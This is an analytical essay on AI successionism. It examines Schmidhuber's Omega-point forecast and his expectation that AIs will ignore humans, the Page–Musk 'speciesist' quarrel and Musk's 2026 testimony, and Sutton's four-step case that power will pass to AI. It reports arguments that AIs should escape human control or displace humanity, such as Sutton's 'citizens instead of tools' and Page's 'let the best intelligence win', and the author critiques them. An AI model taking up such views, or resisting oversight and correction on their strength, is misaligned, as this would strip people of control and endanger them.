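In the 2006 paper, Schmidhuber supported his expectation of rapid change with a pattern in history. He began with computing. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later, Kurt Gödel and others laid the foundations of computer science about a century after that, and the World Wide Web followed in 1990, after roughly another half-century. If every gap is half as long as the one before, the gaps still to come add up to

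25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years,

so an endless series of revolutions would be over by 2040. Schmidhuber called this moment the Omega point, a term he took from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

He then extended the pattern to all of human history, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Some of the events Schmidhuber lists |
|---|---|---|
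| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread out of Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Renaissance, voyages of exploration |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |
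| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, the web |
| ¼ | 2020 | Left open |

Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of not much more than 10 per cent. The oldest two are off by more than that, since archaeologists usually put the main spread out of Africa at least 50,000 years ago and have found likely arrowheads more than 60,000 years old. The older dates also give little support to 2040 in particular. Ten per cent of eight lifetimes is 64 years, so the first seven rows would fit a convergence in 2006, when he was writing, just as well, and at most four events favour 2040.

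Schmidhuber himself raised objections to his prediction. He was born in 1963, admitted that he very much wanted to witness the Omega point, and warned that this might lead him to pick events that fitted the prediction. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who noticed that Western printing began around 1444, that Europeans rediscovered America 48 years later, and that the Reformation came another 24 years after that, and who could have predicted that history would converge in about 1540.

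Schmidhuber suggested that the pattern may come from how people remember. Someone who recalls one big event from the past year, one from the two years before and one from the four years before that will feel that life is speeding up, even if big events have always been equally common. History books may create the same impression over centuries. He left the question open but still uses the pattern. In a May 2026 lecture, according to *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026), he said that the intervals between the great leaps keep getting shorter.

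Schmidhuber has pushed back his hardware forecast. In 2006 he expected computers to become about 1,000 times faster every decade, so that single machines would approach the power of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040. By 2017 he was assuming that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, or only 100 times per decade. He told the consultancy BCG that his networks had 100,000 times fewer connections than the human cortex. Closing that gap would take five tenfold improvements, or 25 years, so he expected a machine to match a single brain in 2041 and all human brains combined a few decades later.

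### "But that's OK"

Schmidhuber welcomes succession. In his 2017 essay, he wrote that humans will play no significant part in spreading intelligence through the cosmos, "but that's OK". The same year, in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said that it might not be desirable for humans to remain the summit of creation. He thinks people should be delighted to help the universe take its next step towards higher complexity, a step he compares to the origin of life.

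But the universe has no wishes that anyone could help to fulfil, and complexity is not good in itself. A war, for example, becomes more complex but no better when a third army joins it. In Schmidhuber's own theory, beauty lies in short descriptions, and he told Fridman that a universe that needed a long one would be ugly. This is compatible with valuing complexity, because a short program can produce an intricate result, such as the digits of pi. But we would still need a reason to prefer intricate machines to people.

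A future full of conscious minds might be such a reason, and Schmidhuber thinks consciousness comes easily. An agent appears in everything it experiences, so a program that compresses those experiences well will develop an internal symbol for the agent. He calls the agent self-aware whenever that symbol is active, and says his lab has had simple conscious machines since the early 1990s. This explains how a machine can include itself in its plans, but a delivery firm's route planner also tracks the firm's own vans, and few people think the planner feels anything.

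Schmidhuber expects a pleasant enough life for those who stay behind. He thinks people will keep inventing what he calls luxury jobs, which aren't needed for survival and mostly involve other people. In 2026 he added that anyone who remains human "for nostalgic reasons" will not be a major decision-maker.

### Ants, frogs and orangutans

Schmidhuber thinks these people will be safe partly because AIs will care mostly about other AIs. He told BCG that politicians are most interested in politicians and frogs in frogs, because similar beings share goals and so can cooperate or compete. We are cleverer than ants, but we don't set out to kill them all, and he said the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. More recent estimates put the ants at closer to a fifth of our weight.

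Ants do well because they are tiny, breed quickly and can live under a paving stone. People need farmland, fresh water and a tolerable climate, which makes us more like orangutans. Hardly anyone dislikes orangutans, but their numbers have fallen steeply, partly because companies want their land for timber and palm oil.

In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), an interviewer asked Schmidhuber whether humans could die out like the Neanderthals. He said no and observed that there are lots of frogs. Frogs are an even worse example, since about two in five amphibian species are now at risk of extinction, largely because people have destroyed their habitats and spread a deadly fungus without wanting to exterminate them. Schmidhuber conceded in the same answer that humans have wiped out many species by accident, so he had ruled out a war of extermination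 but not accidental extinction.

He also said that we should fear those who share our goals, because we have to fight them for the same things. But those with quite different goals can also be rivals if they need the same resource, as farmers and locusts both need wheat.

Schmidhuber's main reply is that AIs won't need to fight us for resources, because space has far more of them. This reply is good for the distant future but weaker for the early years, when the factories, power stations and launch sites would all be on Earth. AIs could also expand into space without abandoning Earth, just as millions of Europeans emigrated to America without emptying Europe. Schmidhuber told Fridman that he expects trillions of types of AI to compete for every niche they can find, and Earth would be one of those niches. Even if nearly all of them ignored Earth, one type that multiplied here could do great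 damage.

AIs that stayed far from Earth could still harm us. If robots started on Mercury and surrounded the Sun with solar panels, they would shade Earth. Leaving a gap for us would mean giving up about one two-billionth of the sunlight. A machine that cared even slightly about people might accept that loss, but an indifferent one would have no reason to.

### Would curious machines protect life?

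Schmidhuber expects AIs to care about life at first, because they will want to understand it and to know where they came from. Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025) summarises an interview that year in which he argued that superintelligent scientists would want to protect life.

Schmidhuber's own formula limits how long an AI would stay interested in life on Earth. Suppose its record of that life takes up 1,000 bits, and study shortens it to 900, then 850, then 825. The rewards are the bits saved at each step, 100, 50 and 25, so their total can never exceed 1,000 however long the AI studies the record. Once it fully understands the record, it gets no more reward. Schmidhuber accepts this limit. He wrote in Scientific American that some AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", and he told Fridman that they will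 then lose interest.

Living things keep producing new data as bacteria evolve and people write songs, so a machine that destroyed them would lose whatever it might still have learned from them. But a curious agent weighs that loss against what it could learn elsewhere, and by then another thousand years of human music might teach it very little.

Even while an AI remains curious about us, it need not treat us kindly, because its reward depends on what it learns and not on what happens to the thing it studies. Biologists who find mice fascinating also dissect them. After health workers eradicated smallpox, scientists kept samples of the virus in two laboratories, and an AI might likewise be satisfied with keeping our genomes, our recordings and a few well-guarded people.

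Schmidhuber told Fridman that AIs' loss of interest in humans would itself bring "some sort of protection". On this view, AIs first spare us because they find us interesting, and they continue to spare us after they lose interest. That works only if their interest lasts until they no longer want anything that we need, which nothing in the formula ensures. In 2024 he added that specialist AI historians would go on studying human civilisation. Their interest might not protect us from other AIs, just as archaeologists' devotion to ancient sites doesn't stop builders from bulldozing some of them.

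He is also optimistic about the nearer future. Companies want to sell products that people like, which he calls a "tremendous bias" towards good AI, and he estimated that only 5 per cent of AI research goes into weapons. He told The Hindu that AIs can learn values as children do, from examples and punishment, though nobody can prove that children who are cleverer than their parents will always do the right thing. These reasons for trust apply while people still sell and raise AIs, but not to the AIs he expects to fill the galaxy, which will have no customers.

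Schmidhuber was less reassuring in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. He wrote that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", and that many AIs would have goals that partly conflict with ours. He thought the survivors would decide in hindsight which values are good, because only survivors promote their values. That is a reasonable prediction about which values will be popular, but if machines wiped out humanity and later approved of it, their approval would not make it right.

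## Did Larry Page call Elon Musk a "speciesist", and what did he mean?

Page very probably called Musk a "speciesist", but the evidence for what he believed is much weaker. Moravec, de Garis and Schmidhuber published their arguments, but Page has not, so we depend on what other people remember of his disagreement with Musk. Musk has since told a jury that this insult is the reason OpenAI exists.

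### An eyewitness account

The earliest detailed account comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, recalls being a guest at a party Musk threw in Napa Valley, California, on 18 July 2015, where Page and Musk debated AI into the early hours. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused him of being "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some forms of life as inferior just because they are made of silicon instead of carbon.

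Tegmark isn't neutral, since Musk pledged in January 2015 to fund his institute's research programme and calls him a friend. But Tegmark also describes Page as thoughtful and soft-spoken, and he published the story before Musk left OpenAI, so nobody can have invented the insult for the later lawsuit. His book is weaker evidence of Page's exact argument. Apart from the insult, Tegmark paraphrases Page's views and supplies the label "digital utopianism" himself. He published his account about two years after the conversation, which took place late at night over drinks.

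### Musk's version and his biographer's

Musk told the story in two television interviews in 2023. In April he told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk with him about AI safety late into the night. He said Page seemed to want "basically a digital god", and that Page called him a speciesist when he asked how they would make sure humanity was okay. According to Futurism, Musk said there were witnesses but didn't name them.

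"Digital god" was Musk's description of what Page wanted. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) changed this to say that Page hoped to "become" one. Musk was also partly guessing at Page's principles. Business Insider reports him saying he thinks Page believes all consciousness, digital or biological, deserves equal treatment. In May, Musk told CNBC that the "final straw" was Page calling him a "specist" for favouring human consciousness over machine consciousness, and said he guessed he was one.

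Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, published a much fuller version that September in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023). In his account, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk replies that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page considers this sentimental nonsense, asks why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable, and calls Musk a "specist". Musk answers that he is pro-human.

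Isaacson presents the scene as word-for-word dialogue but doesn't say who remembered it. Musk is the most likely source, since he talked to Isaacson at length. If he was, the dialogue adds little independent support to what he had already said on television.

### 2013 or 2015?

Isaacson sets the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, also in Napa Valley. The date matters because he uses the quarrel to explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, a London AI company, at the end of that year. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), in the New York Times, places it two years later, at a three-day party in July 2015 for Musk's 44th birthday. Page and Musk sat near a fire pit beside a swimming pool, and some of the more than thirty guests moved closer to listen. Page, who has an ailment of the vocal cords, spoke in a whisper. The reporters interviewed two unnamed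 guests, one of whom might have been Tegmark, so we can't safely count them as two more witnesses.

2015 is the better date, because Tegmark was there and gives the exact day, and Musk turned 44 that June. Isaacson also seems to get the order of events wrong elsewhere. He writes that a disappointing meeting of DeepMind's safety council at SpaceX led Musk to organise his own dinners and to see President Obama in May 2015, but Metz and colleagues date the council meeting to August 2015. Musk and Page were friends who often argued about AI, so they may have had a similar quarrel in 2013, but it is unlikely that the same insult came up at two parties in the same valley.

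Later retellings have confused the story further. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* dates the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. A 2024 episode of the SSC Podcast, an audio version of Scott Alexander's blog, begins with a shortened news report that places Musk's reply at the 2015 party, though Isaacson sets it in 2013.

### Under oath

On 28 April 2026 Musk repeated the story in court. He was suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and others, accusing them of betraying the mission of the nonprofit he had helped to found. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes his testimony: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" This time he gave the year as 2015.

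Musk also made a much more serious claim, testifying that Page had said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humans as long as AI survived, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Neither Tegmark nor the Times attributes any such statement to Page. In Tegmark's account, Page expected a good outcome, which is different from accepting human extinction.

| Account | Date of the quarrel | How the teller knew | What Page reportedly thought |
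|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 18 July 2015 | He was there | Free digital minds will almost certainly bring a good outcome |
| Musk on television, 2023 | Not given | He was there | Superintelligence should come as soon as possible |
| Isaacson, 2023 | 2013 | Not stated | Machines that surpass us are the next stage of evolution |
| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | July 2015 | Two unnamed guests were among their sources | Humans will merge with machines, and the best intelligence will win |
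| Musk in court, 2026 | 2015 | He was there | Human extinction would be fine if AI survived |

The trial did not test any of these claims about what Page said at a party. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Musk, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever among the witnesses, but not Page. After two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) notes that it did not rule on the merits of his complaint. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict.

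Emails made public during the lawsuit bear on Musk's claim about why OpenAI exists. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop AI first, and in June Musk agreed to his outline for a new lab. Both exchanges took place before the party. The insult may have strengthened Musk's resolve, but he and Altman were already planning the lab.

Musk had a strong interest in telling the story this way, because it presented him as having founded OpenAI to protect humanity while he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk argued that only keeping AI away from people who want to make money on it can stop it from "killing us all", and later acknowledged that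 his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. Courthouse News found him monotone on the stand except when he talked about Page. That suggests that the insult still bothered him, but it doesn't show that he remembered the rest of the conversation accurately. Tegmark supports him on the word itself, so the remark about extinction calls for the most caution.

Page has not publicly given his own account of the argument. The Wall Street Journal, in a 2025 essay on AI figures with similar views, reported that he did not respond. His silence is not an admission, since many people would decline to discuss an old argument with a former friend, and he may not have thought it very important. Musk told Isaacson that Page felt betrayed and stopped seeing him because Musk had recruited Sutskever from Google.

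A public remark from 2014 is some evidence that Page cared whether humanity survived. Thier recounts that Page told the interviewer Charlie Rose he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called a worthy goal. But Page may have changed his mind within a year, or may have cared about humanity mainly as a source of future minds.

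### What Page seems to have argued

Page's opinion mattered because he could act on it. While he ran Google, the company won an auction for the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at $44 million, and it bought DeepMind after Page had seen its program play Atari games. Tegmark guessed that if superintelligent digital life fills the universe in his lifetime, it will be because of Page's decisions. But Page founded and funded AI work without writing a theory of where it should lead. His argument has to be pieced together from Tegmark and Metz and colleagues, and it seems to have gone roughly like this:

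- Life should spread through the galaxy and beyond.
- It can do so only in digital form.
- Digital life is therefore the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.
- Many kinds of intelligence will one day compete for resources, and the best will win.
- If people leave digital minds free, the outcome is almost certain to be good.
- People should therefore not try to stop or enslave them.

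Page also worried that paranoia about AI would delay this future and might lead to a military takeover of the technology.

The claim about space travel resembles Schmidhuber's and is plausible, but it supports sending digital minds to other stars, not letting them win a competition for resources on Earth. Calling the next step natural doesn't justify it either, because harmful things such as malaria are also natural.

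Most of Page's argument depends on the word "best". Google's search engine beat its rivals partly because users found what they were looking for, so its success was some evidence of its quality. When minds compete for resources, there are no users to choose the better one. The winners might be wise and kind, or they might just copy themselves quickly and take whatever they can reach. To be confident of a good outcome, Page needed a reason to think the winning minds would also be good, and none of the accounts includes one.

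It is also unclear what Page expected to happen to people. The Times reports that he predicted humans would merge with machines, in which case they might be among the winners. But as with Minsky's similar hope, this would help only the people who took part. If Tegmark reported Page's views correctly, Page was a successionist, but only Musk says he accepted human extinction.

### When is it speciesist to prefer humans?

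Richard Ryder, a British psychologist who had experimented on animals and come to regret it, coined the word "speciesism" in a leaflet in 1970. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom de Garis tried to interest in artilects, made the word famous with his book *Animal Liberation* (1975). In Singer's comparison, a speciesist gives less weight to a being's interests merely because of its species, just as a racist gives less weight to people's interests because of their race.

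Singer's alternative is to give equal consideration to similar interests, so that a given amount of pain matters equally whoever feels it. Treatment can still differ, since a pig has no interest in being able to vote. The principle applies only to beings with interests, and Singer thinks a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any. A boy can therefore harm a mouse by kicking it along the road, but not a stone.

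To show that Musk was a speciesist, Page would have to prove that the machines would have interests and that Musk gave those interests less weight than similar human ones merely because they belonged to machines.

Page seems to have neglected the machines' interests. Over dinner, he told Tegmark that whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. Tegmark himself considers consciousness irrelevant to the danger from AI, because a driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. He is right about the danger, but an accusation of speciesism is about whether somebody has been wronged. If the machines feel nothing, then on Singer's view nobody has been. Some philosophers think that a being with goals could have interests without feelings, but Page would have to argue for that. His argument is stronger in Isaacson's version, where he asks only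 why consciousness would be less valuable *if* a machine had it.

The other parts of the charge are weak as well. Musk was asking for safeguards against the destruction of humanity, and billions of people have an interest in staying alive that counts fully under Singer's principle. To test whether his objection was about species, we can imagine the same danger coming from humans. Suppose a company planned to raise a million human geniuses on an island, expected them to take over the world, and couldn't say what they would do to everyone else. Musk would presumably want safeguards against them too, even though they were human.

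Musk was therefore too quick to agree on CNBC that he was a speciesist. It would be speciesist, in Tegmark's extended sense, to think that a machine's pain matters less than an equal human pain just because it occurs in silicon. But someone can accept that both pains matter equally and still not want conscious machines to replace conscious people.

The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in defence of humans. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and thought we could still reasonably side with our own kind. Singer replied that people have made the same appeal to loyalty on behalf of nations and races. But anyone may resist being killed without claiming that humans are special, so wanting to survive doesn't require Williams's argument.

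### A reply on Page's behalf

Page could answer that Musk wanted more than protection from a massacre. If safeguards keep every digital mind under human control for ever, people might create billions of conscious beings and never let them run their own lives, because some might be dangerous. We would not accept that treatment for any group of humans. People also have a poor record of recognising feelings in others when it would be inconvenient. Into the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that babies hardly felt pain. Page could say that if we demand proof of consciousness before giving digital minds any freedom, we set a test that no human could pass. He would then be right to ask Musk to justify permanent human control with a better reason than species.

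This is a good argument for taking the interests of digital minds seriously, but not for letting the best intelligence win. Singer wanted to protect weaker beings from cleverer ones. Humans easily outcompete mice for resources, but he denies that this entitles us to ignore their pain. Superintelligent machines could outcompete us just as easily, and his principle would forbid them to displace us just because they could. If Page objects to speciesism, he should object just as much to a competition in which the losers' interests are ignored.

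## What does Richard Sutton say about succession to AI?

Sutton, unlike Page, has made his case in public, in lectures from Edmonton to Shanghai. In September 2025 he gave Patel a version short enough to check step by step:

1. No government or other organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
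4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton said that all four seem "clear and sure to happen". He concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it.

### Is it inevitable?

Countries can ban something without agreeing on how the world should be run, even though nobody runs it. In 1987 a group of countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined, including bitter enemies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI news, rejected this part of Sutton's case. He agreed that people should steer towards good futures, but disagreed that AI dominance is the only option or that humans will always be unable to coordinate.

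A ban on superintelligence would be harder to maintain than the ozone treaty. Refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals, but a country that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute if a rival cheated. This makes prevention difficult, but Sutton's argument requires it to be impossible.

Sutton's forecast that researchers will understand intelligence is plausible, but it is stronger than his argument requires. Engineers might build a superintelligence without understanding it, just as farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

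There is also little reason to expect progress to stop at human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a building. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and kept improving past the level of the best humans. People could still decide to stop, though, so this step of the argument depends on the claim that they can't coordinate to do so.

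The claim that intelligence brings power fits humans' dominance over other animals better than it fits some people's power over others. In July 1945, seventy scientists on the atomic bomb project signed a petition urging President Truman to show restraint in using the bomb, but the United States dropped two on Japan within weeks. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and he didn't attribute this to lower intelligence.

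Sutton could make a better argument from the definition of intelligence he prefers. It comes from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Resources help with almost any goal, so something very good at achieving goals will tend to acquire them. But the goal could be to carry out people's decisions, as I. J. Good hoped, and then the machine would acquire resources on our behalf. Sutton told Patel that "the reward function is arbitrary", so he can't rule out such a machine in principle. He would have to argue that nobody could build one reliably, or that less obedient machines would outcompete it.

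Small doubts about each step also add up. Someone who gives each of them a 90 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a chance of

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66,

or about two in three. To be 95 per cent sure of succession, they would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of every step. A two-thirds chance would be a good reason to prepare for succession, but also a good reason to see whether anyone could prevent it.

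The argument sets no date either. NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a report of a lecture at the National University of Singapore, says Sutton expects superintelligent agents to take several decades, and longer if they are to design and replicate things without prompting. His four steps fit a transfer of power over three centuries as well as one over thirty years, so even if succession is inevitable, that gives us no reason to hurry.

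The steps also leave open what happens to people. Sutton allowed for good outcomes, less good ones and bad ones. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about Oak Lab, the company he founded with a former student, an investor asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right. "I don't think that's true at all," he replied, and said the world would become more exciting for them. He was speaking to venture capitalists with whom he had discussed investment that day, so he had reason to sound optimistic. His answer is still compatible with his forecast, because people can lose power and go on leading interesting lives.

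### The age of design

Sutton gives several reasons to welcome succession. One is that people have been trying to understand the mind for thousands of years. In the abstract of a talk at Stanford, Sutton (2023) quoted the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." On this view, creating an intelligent machine would be a triumph for that long effort. But the triumph would be complete once the machine worked and its makers knew why, and giving it control of, say, power stations wouldn't help them understand it any better.

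Sutton's larger reason comes from taking the point of view of the universe instead of a human one. He told Patel that the universe has four great stages. Dust gathered into stars, stars made planets on which life could arise, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He calls living things replicators, meaning that they can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways. People already design buildings and tools, but an AI would be a designed thing that could itself design, and its successors might not depend on replication at all. Sutton thinks we should be proud to bring this about. He used the idea in the title of his first large public talk after the Turing Award, *The Era of Experience & The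 Age of Design* (2025), given at the annual conference of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii).

Replication and design are harder to separate than this suggests. Sutton also told Patel that a digital mind could learn about the world once and then serve as the starting point for others, so each new one would not have to grow up. Copying minds this way is replication, and it would be much faster than biological replication. If some copies spread more than others, natural selection could shape AIs as much as any designer did.

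The transition to his latest stage also differs from the earlier ones because it takes power away from beings who can mind losing it. Nobody lost anything when dust became stars, and as far as anyone knows, life began on a planet with no previous inhabitants. So we could admire the earlier transitions without reservation and still object to this one.

Finally, Sutton suggested that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified that they aren't us. He found it puzzling that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. It may partly be one, as when a couple make a child theirs by deciding to adopt it, though that decision doesn't make the child kind. If we decided to call AIs our offspring, we would feel differently about them and perhaps treat them differently, but we still wouldn't know how they would treat us.

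### Agents that learn for themselves

Sutton's research helps explain why he thinks of advanced AIs as beings with lives of their own. According to the blogger galtay, Sutton told a reinforcement learning conference in 2025 that superintelligent agents are coming, that they will be good for the world, and that reinforcement learning is the way to create them.

The agent he described to Patel has four parts. A policy chooses what to do, a value function predicts how well things will turn out, a perception component works out the present situation, and a model of the world predicts what each action would lead to. The agent improves all four throughout its life by comparing its predictions with what happens. Sutton thinks it has to, because the world contains many other minds, which makes it far more complex than any one mind. For instance, a robot porter in a new hospital would have to learn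 which lift is slow and which nurse hates interruptions, which nobody could have taught it in the factory.

Sutton regards large language models as a dead end because they learn mostly by imitating people and stop adjusting their internal connections once in use. In his influential 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods that make use of growing computing power eventually beat those that rely on built-in human knowledge. His case for succession doesn't depend on his view of language models, since a superintelligent one would also satisfy its third step.

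This kind of learning is in tension with the age of design, though. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton wants to design a mind that contains nothing specific to the world, and that its core might take up only five pages of code. Everything else would come from experience. Oak Lab is aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. Its designers might understand the five pages perfectly but have little idea what the trillion numbers encode, much as parents don't know exactly what their children have learned.

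That comparison helps explain why Sutton is sceptical of control. If an agent keeps learning after it leaves the laboratory, its makers can't settle its behaviour in advance, though they can still choose its reward. The Tech describes how his agents would set themselves sub-problems, like a baby trying to make a toy repeat a sound, but in pursuit of a reward that someone else had chosen.

### Citizens instead of tools

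Well before he founded a company to build AI, Sutton urged researchers in Alberta to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings (Amii, *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote*, 2022). He compared the significance of doing so to the rise of human life on Earth.

Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, at a Toronto conference in June 2023, called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and asked who would have the authority to define them. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so AIs might too, without perfect alignment. He said some AIs should be more like citizens than tools, and that treating powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

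Two weeks later he gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to a list of his talks copied on the blog fishpoint. The title of a podcast interview the next year, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024), sums up his later argument to Patel that ordinary people have never had much say over the future.

In Singapore in June 2025, Sutton called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good", which is hard to reconcile with the bad outcomes he mentioned to Patel that September. Two weeks before the Patel interview came out, he told a Shanghai conference that people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, as the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports. He urged people to embrace AI with courage, pride and a sense of adventure, and he repeated that phrase to an audience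 in Los Angeles in *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026).

By then Sutton was also making a political argument alongside his case for succession. He holds that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid centralised control based on fear. He told the Singapore audience that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He argues that central authorities may abuse their power or burden everyone with rules, and that they get in the way of cooperation, which he called the source of all that is good in the world. He prefers to spread decisions among many people and institutions. The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023, gives its research away so that no country can control it.

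The worry about abuse is reasonable, because a government with sole control of superintelligence could be very hard to remove. But people can call for safety without calling for central control. Decentralisation also needs some way to prevent one participant from taking over. Sutton expects many minds instead of one, and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, argues that no single system could ever learn everything. Having many minds doesn't guarantee that power will be spread out, though, because they could all answer to one leader, as soldiers in an army do.

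People cooperate partly because they need one another. Suppose two neighbours each gain $3,000 a year by trading, and either could steal $10,000 from the other once, which would end the trade for good. Over ten years the trade is worth $30,000 to each, so neither has a reason to steal. Then one of them learns to make nearly everything the other sells, and the trade is worth only $300 a year to her. She would now gain $10,000 by stealing but only $3,000 from ten more years of trade. Sutton forecasts that AIs will gain intelligence, resources and power, which would leave humans, like the other neighbour, with less and less to offer.

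At the Toronto session, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said the historical record contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. One counterexample to Agüera y Arcas's claim is the moa, a giant flightless bird that the first people to settle New Zealand hunted to extinction within about two centuries.

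Sutton's remedy is to change the world AIs live in instead of changing the AIs. He told an audience at NUS that people brought up where cooperation isn't rational won't cooperate, and that he wants AIs to see cooperation as natural. This is sensible, but the contrast is misleading because surroundings and rewards determine what a reinforcement learner becomes. Anyone who arranges an AI's world to encourage cooperation is therefore changing the AI. Sutton and the people who want to align AI with human values may disagree more about who should influence it than about whether to influence it.

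### Patel's objections

Patel accepted all four steps but was still worried. He said that counting AIs as part of humanity needn't comfort us, because the Nazis were human too and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis.

Sutton replied that most people have little influence over what happens, and that a lot depends on how you feel about change. He thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel answered that a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being offered. Patel's argument is stronger, because people who can't influence an outcome still have good reason to prefer one that treats them well.

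Sutton also warned against feeling entitled to have things always go well for us because we were here first. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve in one particular way, because people who want different futures will come into conflict. He suggested working on goals closer to home instead, such as our families. But large events can still disrupt local goals. A farmer who attends only to her own fields can lose them when somebody dams the valley. And if imposing one future on everybody is aggressive, that complaint applies at least as much to the people building superintelligence as to those asking them to stop.

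Patel then offered a gentler comparison: good parents don't decide that their son will be president, but they try to give him values that would make him behave decently if he were. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel said he didn't think so, but suggested that we could still teach AIs integrity, such as being honest and refusing harmful requests. Most parents agree that their children shouldn't lie to them, even if they disagree about religion and taxes.

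Sutton's question is also a problem for his own approach, because somebody has to choose a reinforcement learning agent's reward even when people disagree about values. Sutton seemed willing to accept a version of Patel's suggestion. He said that people do try to teach children general principles, though each generation will still develop values that its parents find strange.

He added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this a very important point. This reply is the hardest to reconcile with the four steps. He may mean only that nobody should have to accept a brain implant or work for a machine. But, as with Moravec's robots that nobody has to buy, people who refused both would still live in a world where AIs held most of the power. If most people rejected that world, succession could not be both inevitable and voluntary.

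### Barto and Silver

Andrew Barto, who supervised Sutton's doctorate and shared the Turing Award with him, is much more cautious about AI. He told Brodsky, in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, that alignment is "a non-trivial problem". He hoped that reinforcement learning could lead AI to incorporate its users' values, but had no prescription for how to do it. He wanted designers to specify rewards carefully so that a system wouldn't do something unexpected and possibly harmful. He also saw no use in making human-level intelligence a goal, since trying to understand the human mind is different from trying to build a machine that equals it. Sutton treats these as the same project when he appeals to the old effort to understand ourselves.

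TechSpot reports that Barto criticised companies for releasing AI to millions of people without safeguards. The article says that he and Sutton both compared this to engineers testing a bridge by opening it to the public. If Sutton did endorse the comparison, he accepts at least one call for safety that is unrelated to centralised control.

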